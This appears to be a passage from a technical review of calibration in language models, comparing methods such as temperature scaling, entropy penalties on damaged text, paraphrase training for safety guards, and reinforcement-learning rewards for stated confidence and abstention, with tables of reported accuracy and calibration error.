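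In classification, the original labels and human judgement can agree on how confident a model should be. The ordinary MNLI classifier of Gupta and colleagues had an average confidence of about 95% on examples with alphabetically sorted hypotheses, and its predictions stayed the same for 79.1% of them. Even if sorting had corrected every error it made on the intact examples, which was 12.7% of them, its accuracy on sorted text could not have exceeded 91.8%. It was therefore overconfident by both standards. After training with the penalty, its predictions stayed the same on about 35% of damaged examples, close to chance, and crowd workers also labelled 35% correctly. A confidence of about one third would fit both standards.

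Undamaged text can raise the same problem when people disagree about it. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) used ChaosNLI, a set of inference examples with 100 human judgements each. Suppose 50 people choose entailment, 40 neutral and 10 contradiction. One model gives these labels probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, and another reproduces the human split. With the Brier score summed over all labels, where lower is better, the confident model scores 0.001 against the majority label and the other scores 0.42. Against the human split, the confident model scores 0.37 and the other scores 0.

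Dogah fitted one temperature to ordinary single labels and another to the human judgements on half of ChaosNLI. For the language models, the temperature fitted to human judgements was about 2.2 to 3.5 times as high, which makes the models much less confident. But the two temperatures were fitted to different examples as well as different kinds of labels, and ChaosNLI's examples are unusually ambiguous. In five of the six language comparisons, the higher temperature also reduced ECE against the majority labels, in one case from 0.241 to 0.041. Much of the original overconfidence was therefore an error whether measured against the majority labels or the human judgements.

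Human answers to damaged questions could provide a better target for the penalty than the uniform distribution. The target would leave substantial probability on the answers readers can still find when sentences are shuffled, and would be nearly uniform when the question is missing.

### Better calibration with lower accuracy

On valid text the original label is the right standard, but calibration and accuracy can still move in opposite directions. Suppose two models answer questions from a new source. Model A's confidence is always 0.90, and it gets 60% right. Model B's is always 0.55, and it gets 55% right, so it is better calibrated but less accurate.

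| | Model A | Model B | Model A with confidence lowered to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Confidence | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| ECE | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

When confidence is constant, the Brier score equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy) plus the square of the gap between confidence and accuracy. This gives 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33 for model A and 0.2475 + 0 = 0.2475 for model B. Model B scores better on both ECE and the Brier score, even though its accuracy is five percentage points lower. ECE does not penalize the lower accuracy, and the Brier score penalizes it by only 0.0075, compared with 0.09 for model A's overconfidence.

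Lowering model A's confidence to 0.60 without changing its answers makes it the best on every measure, but the developer needs labelled examples from the new source to know that 0.60 is right. Without them, which model is better depends on how its answers are used. Model A is better for someone who acts on every answer. But someone who acts only on answers with confidence above 0.8 would accept all of model A's answers, 40% of them wrong, and none of model B's.

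Real models show the same pattern. Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained two classifiers to sort newsgroup texts into 15 categories. A small convolutional network had 83.9% accuracy and an ECE of 0.040. BERT was more accurate, at 87.4%, but its ECE was worse, at 0.095, so choosing by ECE alone would mean picking the less accurate classifier.

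### Calibrating on clean text does little for damaged text

If poor calibration caused the confident answers to nonsense, correcting it on ordinary text should make those answers less confident. Gupta and colleagues tested this on MNLI with label smoothing, temperature scaling and focal loss. Focal loss multiplies the usual cross-entropy by a power of (1 − p), where p is the probability of the right label. With a power of 2, an example at p = 0.9 contributes 1% of its usual loss, so training does little to raise the model's confidence on it.

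The last three columns show the percentage of damaged examples that kept their original label.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Word order changed | Words deleted or overwritten | Crude translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.3 | 0.11 | 82.4 | 60.7 | 57.0 |
| Label smoothing | 86.9 | 0.06 | 81.9 | 59.5 | 56.3 |
| Focal loss | 87.0 | 0.05 | 80.4 | 60.3 | 56.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 87.3 | 0.09 | 81.5 | 59.2 | 57.0 |

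Focal loss cut ECE by more than half, but none of the methods reduced agreement by more than two points. Even those small reductions may be noise. Temperature scaling can't change a model's top label, so its agreement figures should match those of ordinary training exactly, yet two of the three are lower, by 0.9 and 1.5 points. Something else must have differed between the runs, perhaps the random choices used to damage the text.

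The methods may have made the model somewhat less sure of the labels it kept, a change this test can't detect. They could not easily separate damaged text from intact text. The ordinary model's confidence averaged 98.3% on intact MNLI examples and 94.6% on damaged ones. On the paraphrase dataset QQP, the averages were 98.9% and 98.8%. That small gap helps explain why a confidence threshold alone caught only 29% of damaged QQP examples.

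### Pushing predictions towards uniform away from the data

Kong and colleagues penalized confidence on altered inputs, partly to improve calibration. They altered the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, instead of the words themselves. The method adds random noise to a training text's embeddings, then shifts them in the direction that most increases the model's error, changing each number by at most 0.001. Training then rewards high-entropy predictions on the altered embeddings, with λ = 1.

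The shifted points don't correspond to actual text, so people cannot check whether they have lost their meaning. Kong and colleagues instead rely on earlier work suggesting that the direction of the shift leads away from real data. Calibration depended heavily on the size of the shift. When it was too small, the model became underconfident on ordinary text, which sharply raised expected calibration error (ECE).

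The full method also includes interpolation, which moves a training text slightly towards another one and mixes their labels in a ratio of 9 to 1. The table shows the two parts separately. The outliers for the 15-category classifier were texts from five other newsgroup categories, and those for the 20-category classifier were film reviews.

| Training | Accuracy, 15 categories (%) | ECE | Outlier score | Accuracy, 20 categories (%) | ECE | Outlier score |
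|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4 | 0.092 | 2.7 | 84.6 | 0.116 | 21.7 |
| Penalty on altered inputs | 86.5 | 0.065 | 6.2 | 83.9 | 0.080 | 55.4 |
| Interpolation, setting with lowest ECE | 88.7 | 0.028 | 7.9 | 85.7 | 0.044 | 38.0 |
| Both | 87.4 | 0.037 | 9.7 | 84.5 | 0.044 | 63.9 |
| Label smoothing | 87.5 | 0.044 | 5.7 | 85.0 | 0.062 | 41.1 |
| Entropy term on ordinary inputs | 87.7 | 0.072 | 8.8 | 84.8 | 0.061 | 47.0 |

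The penalty alone cut ECE by about 30% in both cases and lowered accuracy by 0.9 and 0.7 points. So training a model to be less confident on altered inputs can improve its calibration on ordinary ones. But interpolation and label smoothing reduced ECE further without lowering accuracy. The penalty had a clearer advantage in recognising film reviews, where it raised the outlier score from 21.7 to 55.4.

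Label smoothing also reduced ECE on all six of the paper's classification tasks, from a range of 0.067 to 0.116 down to a range of 0.036 to 0.062, and accuracy changed by less than half a point. All of these ECE figures are for in-domain data.

The outlier score favours low confidence. It is the F1 for flagging every input below a confidence threshold, averaged over thresholds up to 0.5. In an example from the paper, two valid inputs have confidence 0.90 and 0.95. One model gives two outliers 0.80 and 0.85, and another gives them 0.10 and 0.15. Both models separate the groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but their outlier scores are 0 and 77 on a scale of 0 to 100. Temperature scaling raised the score for film reviews from 21.7 to 32.6, although it applies the same correction to every input. Some of the penalty's improvement may also come from lower confidence overall.

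Kong and colleagues' out-of-distribution experiment tested outlier detection, since none of the inputs had a right answer among the available labels. They did not measure accuracy on valid text from a new source. This omission matters because the image classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained with uniform targets lost up to 15 points of accuracy on noisy images, while their accuracy on clean ones hardly changed. A loss of less than one point on familiar newsgroup texts therefore doesn't rule out a larger loss on text from a new source.

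### Lowering confidence with distance

A model can also become less confident on unfamiliar text without any further training. Gasparin and Detommaso (2024), in *Distance-aware Calibration for Pre-trained Language Models*, mix each prediction with a uniform one according to how far the input lies from the training data:

new pⱼ = e^(−φd) × pⱼ + (1 − e^(−φd)) / K

Here d is the distance from the input's internal representation to its nearest neighbours in the training set, K is the number of labels, and φ controls how quickly confidence falls. This d is unrelated to the drop in probability that Shinoda and colleagues used. The label probabilities stay the same for an input very close to the training data and become almost equal for one very far away. The labels are always ranked in the same order of probability, so accuracy doesn't change.

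In one example, a classifier rated "simple in form but rich with human events" positive with a probability of 1.00. With four letters replaced, as in "sKmple in fo#m", it rated the sentence negative, again with a probability of 1.00. The correction lowered this to 0.58, so the original prediction kept a weight of only 0.16. The answer is still wrong, but the lower probability gives a user a reason to doubt it. A person can easily read the damaged review, so a better model would have kept the right answer.

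Gasparin and Detommaso report that the method improved calibration under every kind and level of typing noise they tried, with larger gains at higher levels. They also tested it on valid text from new sources. They trained the paraphrase models on Quora questions and tested them on sentences from Twitter, and they trained the inference models on SNLI and tested them on MNLI. Each table cell gives ECE on the original source, then on the new one.

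| Model and task | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Distance correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, paraphrases | 0.056 / 0.113 | 0.008 / 0.075 | 0.021 / 0.038 |
| RoBERTa, paraphrases | 0.064 / 0.124 | 0.026 / 0.087 | 0.016 / 0.044 |
| BERT, inference | 0.050 / 0.136 | 0.015 / 0.062 | 0.027 / 0.028 |
| RoBERTa, inference | 0.049 / 0.116 | 0.010 / 0.045 | 0.026 / 0.066 |

Without correction, the models' ECE at least roughly doubled on the new source. The distance correction gave the lowest ECE there in three of the four cases, but temperature scaling did better than the distance correction on the original source in three of the four.

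This is the best evidence that making a model somewhat less confident on unfamiliar text can improve its calibration, but it doesn't show that the penalty would do so. The correction lowers confidence gradually, whereas a model that has learned to detect damage may give uniform predictions on some valid passages and remain as confident as before on the rest.

The distance correction also depends on examples of unfamiliar text, because researchers choose φ partly by how well the corrected confidence separates familiar inputs from outliers. Its results were worst and most variable when the outliers were IMDB film reviews, especially for a classifier trained on SST-2 film reviews.

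### Training for the same verdict on paraphrases

Training a model to respond the same way to changes that preserve meaning can also improve calibration. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) studied guard models, which judge whether another model's response is safe. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41.

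A language model wrote paraphrases of each response and then filtered out any that changed the meaning. The guard was trained, without human labels, to move all its scores for a set of paraphrases towards one target. The target depends on how the scores are distributed after conversion to log-odds. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, so that a few lenient scores don't raise it. If a few score much lower, the target is the 75th percentile, and if the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th.

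Pinneri and Louizos report that this training reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 40% without a calibration objective. The largest reduction in their tables is about 35%, and average ECE across the six guards fell by 11%. The table compares the training with temperature scaling on BeaverTails, a dataset with human safety labels that the paraphrase training did not use.

| Guard model | Accuracy, before → after training (%) | ECE before | ECE after training | ECE, temperature scaling only | ECE, both |
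|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 68.4 → 71.6 | 0.287 | 0.186 | 0.181 | 0.120 |
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 72.5 → 74.6 | 0.256 | 0.182 | 0.174 | 0.118 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 80.1 → 80.5 | 0.047 | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.073 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 81.2 → 83.3 | 0.087 | 0.130 | 0.087 | 0.045 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 47.8 → 49.0 | 0.484 | 0.428 | 0.322 | 0.220 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 47.6 → 48.6 | 0.484 | 0.444 | 0.385 | 0.237 |

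Paraphrase training worsened calibration in both Granite Guardian models, which were well calibrated to begin with, and nearly doubled the smaller one's expected calibration error (ECE). Temperature scaling alone gave a lower ECE than paraphrase training for all six models, though it needs labelled data. Combining the two gave the lowest ECE for every model except the smaller Granite Guardian.

Consistency alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. When Pinneri and Louizos used the plain average of the scores as the target, the larger guards changed their verdict on 13.8% of ambiguous responses, compared with 28.7% for the more elaborate target. Yet average ECE across all six guards stayed at 0.273 with the plain average, while the elaborate target cut it to 0.242. The plain average also lowered accuracy, apparently because it pushed safety scores up. The elaborate target favours lower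 scores, which may have corrected a tendency to call responses safe too readily, and this could account for part of the gain in accuracy and calibration.

The paper also claims the reverse, that better calibration makes verdicts more consistent. Temperature scaling cut ShieldGemma 2B's rate of changed verdicts in the ambiguous range from 51% to 3%. But scaling can't move a score across the 0.5 cut-off, so it didn't change any verdicts itself. With a temperature of 5, a score of 0.98 becomes about 0.69, which adds a stable response to the ambiguous range and lowers the rate there. In the appendix, the rates on each side of 0.5 are identical before and after scaling.

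### Shortcuts behind a low calibration error

A model can have a very low ECE on familiar data and still rely on shortcuts, which is why the theorems linking calibration to accuracy on new data require calibration in several domains.

Bihani and Rayz, in *The Reliability Paradox*, looked for this pattern in five models and eight classification tasks. They used gradients to find the three words that contributed most to each prediction. They counted a prediction as using a shortcut if these words were among the 5% most strongly associated with the predicted label in the data. On AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic, every model had an ECE of 0.01, and between 92% and 97% of predictions used shortcuts by this definition.

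Some of these predictions were clearly wrong for the reason suspected. A story about the United States seeking better ties with "oil-rich" Venezuela belonged under world news, but a model labelled it business. However, the definition is broad enough to count "awesome" as a shortcut in a positive film review, although the word is good evidence almost anywhere. Bihani and Rayz did not measure accuracy on new data, so they can't say how many of the associations would fail there.

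They also conclude that better calibrated models rely more on shortcuts, but their results support this less well. When detecting hateful tweets, models used shortcuts about as much as on AG News, but their ECE was between 0.36 and 0.48. For film reviews, they report an ECE of at least 0.44 for models with F1 scores of about 90 to 95. An ECE that high would require confidence near 0.5 on most correct answers, whereas Gupta and colleagues found that RoBERTa's average confidence on the same dataset was 99.75%. The AG News figures are more plausible, and are enough to show that a model with a low ECE on familiar data can still rely heavily on words that merely correlate with a label.

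ECE penalises correct answers given with too little confidence, although Bihani and Rayz write that it does not. Under their formula, a group of answers that are all correct at 0.6 confidence has a gap of 0.4. This matters because the training penalty's likely fault on valid text is underconfidence.

### The missing figures in question answering

Few of these experiments measured both accuracy and calibration on valid data from a new source, and none that penalised confidence on damaged or altered inputs measured both.

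| Method | ECE on familiar data | ECE on valid new data | Accuracy on valid new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration methods (Gupta and colleagues) | Lower | Not reported | Not reported |
| Penalty on altered embeddings (Kong and colleagues) | Lower | Not reported | Not reported |
| Distance correction (Gasparin and Detommaso) | Lower | Lower | Unchanged by design |
| Paraphrase training (Pinneri and Louizos) | Not reported | Lower for four of six models | 0.4 to 3.2 points higher |
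| Penalty in question answering (Shinoda and colleagues) | Not reported | Not reported | Between −44.3 and +0.8 F1 |

The penalty lowered accuracy on familiar text by less than one point in Kong and colleagues' tests. The largest apparent mismatch between confidence and accuracy is on damaged text, but this depends on whether the original label still counts as correct. Valid questions from new domains don't have this ambiguity, but Shinoda and colleagues reported no calibration figures. On ordinary SQuAD questions, entropy and F1 barely changed, so calibration probably didn't change much either.

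On Natural Questions, a calibration figure reported without accuracy could be badly misleading. RoBERTa's F1 fell from 61.8 to 17.5 after training with shuffled sentences. Suppose, for illustration, that F1 is the share of right answers, that the ordinary model's confidence was always 0.80, and that the penalised model's was close to zero. The ordinary model would be overconfident by about 0.18 and the penalised model underconfident by about 0.175, so their ECE would be almost the same.

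The Brier score on the top answer would even favour the collapsed model, at 0.175 compared with 0.27 for the ordinary one. This version only compares a model's confidence in its top answer with whether that answer is right, so a model that always answered wrongly with zero confidence would score a perfect 0. Summing the squared errors over every possible span corrects this. The collapsed model would then score about 1.0 and the ordinary one about 0.65, assuming the ordinary model spread its remaining probability thinly.

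These confidence values are invented, but the real ones would be easy to get from the trained models, which already produce a probability for every start and end position.

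## Training current large language models to express uncertainty

The experiments on damaged text used models that choose from a fixed list of labels or passage positions, so a penalty could spread their predictions evenly over that list. Current large language models write their answers instead of choosing from a fixed list. They can also state how confident they are, and much of their later training uses reinforcement learning, so developers can encourage them to express doubt by changing what earns a reward.

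### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

Most reasoning training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 on average and answering "I don't know" earns 0, so training favours guessing. The reward also doesn't depend on stated confidence, so the model gains nothing by stating a confidence of 0.1 instead of 0.9.

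Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier term from this reward. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the stated confidence:

reward = c − (q − c)²

For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true probability of being right. The expected reward is then p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model should also give its best answer. The table compares three policies for the question where the model's guess has a 10% chance of being right. "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer with zero confidence.

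| Policy | Right-or-wrong reward | With Brier term | Brier term alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guess, stated confidence 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| Guess, stated confidence 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.63 | −0.73 |

The combined reward penalizes overconfident guesses, but a guess with well-calibrated confidence still scores slightly higher than "I don't know". A model that maximizes this reward should therefore answer every question and give low confidence to the doubtful answers. A developer who wants the model to abstain would have to reward abstention separately.

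Training on the Brier term alone could reward deliberately wrong answers. If the model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, an honest attempt scores −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. Damani and colleagues point out that adding a reward for right answers removes this incentive only if the calibration term has a suitable limit. The Brier term meets this condition because it never subtracts more than 1. With a logarithmic penalty instead, an answer with an even chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the deliberately wrong answer would again score higher.

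### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues used their method, RLCR, to train the language model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They kept both paragraphs in a third of the examples, removed one in another third, and removed both in the remaining third. Each example also included enough irrelevant paragraphs to bring the total to eight.

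These inputs resemble the damaged text of the earlier experiments, but the penalty in those experiments trains the model to make a uniform prediction on every damaged input. RLCR compares the model's answer with the original answer, so a model that remembers a fact from pre-training earns the full reward for stating it confidently, even with both paragraphs missing.

On HotpotQA, RLCR had almost the same accuracy as training with the right-or-wrong reward (62.1% against 63.0%) and a much lower ECE (0.03 against 0.37). The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward had an ECE equal to its error rate, as expected if it stated nearly full confidence in every answer.

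Damani and colleagues then tested the models on six other datasets, covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, science and mathematics. RLCR averaged 56.2% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for the right-or-wrong reward and 53.3% for the model before training. Training with the right-or-wrong reward worsened calibration on these datasets, raising ECE from 0.40 to 0.46, while RLCR lowered it to 0.21.

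The gain of 2.3 points in accuracy on new data did not recur when Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics problems and tested on five other datasets. Accuracy on those datasets was 50.9% with RLCR and 52.5% with the right-or-wrong reward, although RLCR again roughly halved ECE, from 0.49 to 0.25. In one variant, the model first learned from 500 worked examples with discussions of uncertainty by another model, DeepSeek-R1. This variant had the lowest ECE on new data, 0.18, but its accuracy was 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. They suspect that the worked examples made it lose other abilities.

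Much of the improvement in calibration was possible without changing the answers. Damani and colleagues trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict whether the first model's HotpotQA answers were right. Using the second model's predictions as confidence scores reduced ECE on the six new datasets from 0.46 to 0.24, close to RLCR's 0.21. RLCR had a better Brier score (0.21 against 0.27) and needs only one model.

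RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Adding the same analysis to the model with the right-or-wrong reward reduced its ECE on new data only from 0.46 to 0.39. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised its ECE from 0.21 to 0.26 and left accuracy at 56.5%. The reward therefore affected calibration more than the analysis did.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) has the model state its confidence twice, before it reasons and after it answers. Before reasoning, it can only estimate how often it would solve the question. If three of eight sampled responses to a question are right, the target for this estimate is 0.375 in all eight. After answering, the model can judge its particular answer, so the target is 1 in the three right responses and 0 in the other five. The reward includes a term for a right answer and a squared-error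 term for each estimate.

They trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems, then tested them on GPQA (difficult science questions), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (short questions about obscure facts). Accuracy on these datasets was between 1.9 points lower and 0.1 points higher than with the right-or-wrong reward, and ECE was at least 0.235 lower in every case.

When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, ECE rose on all three new datasets for both models. On the mathematics problems, however, the swap slightly lowered the smaller model's ECE, from 0.028 to 0.024. A developer who tested only on familiar data could therefore have chosen the version with worse calibration on new data.

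A model can still be quite overconfident after a large improvement in calibration. On SimpleQA, CALIBER cut the smaller model's ECE from 0.789 to 0.296. Both models answered only about 5% of the questions correctly, so an ECE of 0.296 corresponds to an average confidence of about 35% if the model was overconfident throughout. The smaller model's Brier score with CALIBER was 0.163, whereas giving every answer a confidence of 5% would score about 0.048.

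Finlay and colleagues also retrained their models with RLCR. In five of six comparisons on new data, accuracy was within 1.2 points of that of the same model trained with the right-or-wrong reward. In the sixth, the larger model scored 42.8% on GPQA with RLCR, compared with 59.9% with the right-or-wrong reward, although its ECE was better (0.130 compared with 0.400). Its accuracy on the mathematics problems was only 0.7 points lower with RLCR, so the GPQA loss could not have been predicted from results on familiar data, just as RoBERTa's collapse on Natural Questions could not have been predicted from its results on SQuAD. The GPQA test has only 198 questions, but a 17-point loss is too large to be explained by the choice of questions. It could still be peculiar to that training run.

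### Softening the answer probabilities

RLCR and CALIBER reward a confidence that the model writes out. Two other methods from 2026 change the probabilities of the answers themselves.

In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) raise entropy on ordinary inputs rather than damaged ones. Their method, CALM, gives each token in the vocabulary its own temperature and offset in the training loss. It adjusts these settings to raise entropy on held-out inputs, while requiring the model's weights to fit the training answers as well as they can under the current settings. This requirement should keep the higher entropy from making the model's answers less accurate.

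Jin and colleagues trained four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses, and tested them on 3,000 multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and other subjects. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell for all four. Accuracy stayed within one point of the original for only two models, although the paper describes it as preserved. Vicuna gained 0.25 points and OLMo lost 0.75, while Llama lost 2.35 and Mistral lost 8.2. The researchers chose the training settings with the lowest ECE among those that kept more than 80% of the original accuracy, which allowed large losses.

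Jin and colleagues also measured general ability on five standard tests of common sense and school science. After training on Alpaca, the average score barely changed for OLMo and fell by 0.3 points for Vicuna, 2.1 for Mistral and 5.8 for Llama. After training on multiple-choice questions like those in the main test, none of the four models did worse on these tests.

Two simpler versions raise entropy without CALM's requirement. One adds an entropy term with a fixed weight, much like the original term of Pereyra and colleagues. It changed the accuracy of three models by less than two points but reduced Mistral's from 59.8% to 44.2%. The other alternates between fitting the answers and raising entropy. It improved Mistral's ECE from 0.335 to 0.092, but accuracy fell to 25.8%, about what guessing among four options would give.

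Jin and colleagues also trained the models on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and had them write answers to TriviaQA questions. They measured confidence as the share of sampled answers with the same meaning. CALM reduced the average ECE across the four models from 0.085 to 0.067, though OLMo's ECE rose very slightly. According to the paper, the models' accuracy was as high as before or higher.

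Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, observed that models are often best calibrated early in fine-tuning, and that later training increases confidence a lot but accuracy only a little. Their method, EUA-Cal, saves a copy of the model from this early stage and penalizes the final model for departing from the copy's predictions. It also averages the copy's internal representations for each answer label. An example that lies between two averages gets a target divided between those two labels, while an example close to a single average gets a confident target.

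When Llama3-8B was fine-tuned on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, EUA-Cal cut ECE by about half or more on three other datasets: the harder ARC-Challenge, SciQ (more science questions) and CommonsenseQA. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell by 2.2 points, well beyond the variation between runs. An existing method called IB-EDL, which trains a model to output an amount of evidence for each answer, kept accuracy on ARC-Challenge at 79.8% and cut ECE from 0.183 to 0.111, compared with 0.093 for EUA-Cal.

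Calibration depended on when the copy was saved. Xie and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.017 on ARC-Easy with an early copy and 0.066 with a late one, which was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. Keeping a model close to an older version of itself therefore isn't enough to calibrate it if the older version is already overconfident.

### Changes in accuracy and calibration on new data

The next table compares each method with its baseline on new data. The baseline for RLCR and CALIBER is training with a right-or-wrong reward, for CALM it is the original chat model, and for EUA-Cal it is ordinary fine-tuning.

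| Method and model | New data | Accuracy (%) | Change (points) | ECE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on HotpotQA | Six datasets | 53.9 → 56.2 | +2.3 | 0.46 → 0.21 | −0.25 |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on mathematics | Five datasets | 52.5 → 50.9 | −1.6 | 0.49 → 0.25 | −0.24 |
| CALIBER, 7B | GPQA | 38.6 → 38.2 | −0.4 | 0.609 → 0.093 | −0.516 |
| CALIBER, 7B | TriviaQA | 64.5 → 63.0 | −1.5 | 0.317 → 0.082 | −0.235 |
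| CALIBER, 7B | SimpleQA | 4.9 → 5.0 | +0.1 | 0.789 → 0.296 | −0.493 |
| CALIBER, 30B | GPQA | 59.9 → 58.0 | −1.9 | 0.400 → 0.025 | −0.375 |
| CALIBER, 30B | TriviaQA | 57.4 → 57.0 | −0.4 | 0.418 → 0.111 | −0.307 |
| CALIBER, 30B | SimpleQA | 5.1 → 4.9 | −0.2 | 0.942 → 0.399 | −0.543 |
| CALM, Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | Multiple choice | 66.80 → 64.45 | −2.35 | 0.178 → 0.105 | −0.073 |
| CALM, Vicuna-7B | Multiple choice | 44.70 → 44.95 | +0.25 | 0.058 → 0.038 | −0.020 |
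| CALM, OLMo-2-7B | Multiple choice | 59.70 → 58.95 | −0.75 | 0.112 → 0.088 | −0.024 |
| CALM, Mistral-7B | Multiple choice | 59.80 → 51.60 | −8.20 | 0.335 → 0.082 | −0.253 |
| EUA-Cal, Llama3-8B | ARC-Challenge | 79.81 → 77.59 | −2.22 | 0.183 → 0.093 | −0.090 |
| EUA-Cal, Llama3-8B | SciQ | 92.43 → 92.17 | −0.26 | 0.067 → 0.025 | −0.042 |
| EUA-Cal, Llama3-8B | CommonsenseQA | 72.07 → 73.11 | +1.04 | 0.254 → 0.125 | −0.129 |

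ECE fell in all 15 comparisons. Accuracy rose in four and fell in eleven, three times by more than two points. Training can improve calibration but has not reliably improved accuracy on new domains.

Most of the accuracy losses are small compared with RoBERTa's 44 points, perhaps because of where the model expresses uncertainty. RLCR and CALIBER report confidence after the answer, so it can fall without making the competing answers equally likely. Zhang and colleagues protected their image classifiers similarly, by separating the warning about an unfamiliar input from the class probabilities. CALM evens out the answer probabilities directly, and it has the largest loss in the table. But reporting confidence separately does not always prevent a large loss, since RLCR lost 17 points on GPQA. The methods also differ in their models and training data. None of the models trained in these experiments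 has more than 30 billion parameters.

### Training on questions altered to be unanswerable

The closest modern counterpart of the penalty is a reward for refusing damaged questions. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, showed why such a reward might be needed. They trained four models on competition mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward, and all four became less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. On one set of unanswerable word problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%.

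They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini produced these by deleting a necessary fact, making one vague, adding an impossible condition, asking about something the problem never mentions, or deleting the question. A response earned a reward of 1 only if it said "I don't know" to an altered problem or gave the right answer to an intact one. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

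The table compares training with and without the altered problems. The first three columns of figures give refusal rates on unanswerable questions, and the last gives average accuracy across five sets of solvable mathematics problems. All figures are percentages.

| Model | UMWP (word problems) | SelfAware (factual questions) | Altered competition problems | Accuracy on solvable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
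| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 1 → 73 | 52.8 → 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 2 → 90 | 53.4 → 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 0 → 1 | 49.4 → 47.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 0 → 75 | 33.8 → 31.8 |

The three larger models learned to refuse most unanswerable questions and lost between 2.0 and 3.6 points of accuracy on solvable ones. The largest losses were on AMC23, a set of only 40 problems, where the smallest model lost 10 points although it had hardly learned to refuse. Some of the apparent loss in accuracy may therefore be noise.

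A short calculation shows why the share of altered problems matters. Suppose the model thinks a problem has probability u of being altered, and that it would solve the intact version with probability p. Refusing earns u on average, while answering earns (1 − u)p, so refusing pays whenever

p < u / (1 − u)

If the model can't tell altered problems from intact ones, u is the share of altered problems in the training data. When that share is 10%, the model should refuse only problems it would solve less than 11% of the time, so it loses few right answers. At 30%, the threshold rises to 43%. At 50%, it reaches 100%, and the model should refuse every problem it is not certain to solve.

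The results moved in the direction this calculation predicts, but the models did much better than the worst case because they could partly recognise the altered problems. When 50% of the training problems were altered, Qwen2.5-7B refused about 95% of unanswerable questions, but its average accuracy on solvable ones fell from about 55% to 45%. Llama's accuracy fell from 36% to 25%, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's stayed between 50% and 53% at every share of altered problems. The smallest model learned to refuse only when at least 30% of the problems were altered.

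Errors in the altered problems may add to the harm. Shi and colleagues checked 300 of the problems o3-mini altered by hand and judged 87% correct. If some of the others were still solvable, training rewarded the model for refusing problems it could have solved.

A model could also have learned to recognise o3-mini's editing, just as the earlier models may have learned to recognise shuffled text. The high refusal rates on UMWP, a separate dataset labelled by people, are evidence against this. But Shi and colleagues based their five kinds of alteration on those in UMWP, so the result is better evidence of transfer to a new source than to a new kind of unanswerable question.

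SelfAware is a better test of transfer between kinds. It asks factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, rather than problems with a deleted number. Refusal rates on it rose to 94% and 99% for the two larger Qwen models. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. However, a model that refused every question outside mathematics would score 100% on SelfAware, and the five solvable test sets would not reveal the problem because they were all mathematical. Both models refused SelfAware questions more often than the altered problems they had trained on. This could reflect a general reluctance to answer such questions, or questions about aliens could be easier to recognise as unanswerable. Testing the same models on ordinary factual questions would help to separate these explanations.

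Refusal rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. Shi and colleagues counted only the exact words "I don't know" in the final answer, so an answer that only explained which number was missing would not count. AbstentionBench counts such explanations as abstention. Its results are consistent with the fall in refusals under the right-or-wrong reward. According to Damani and colleagues, they show that language models struggle to abstain when they should, and that reasoning training often makes this worse.

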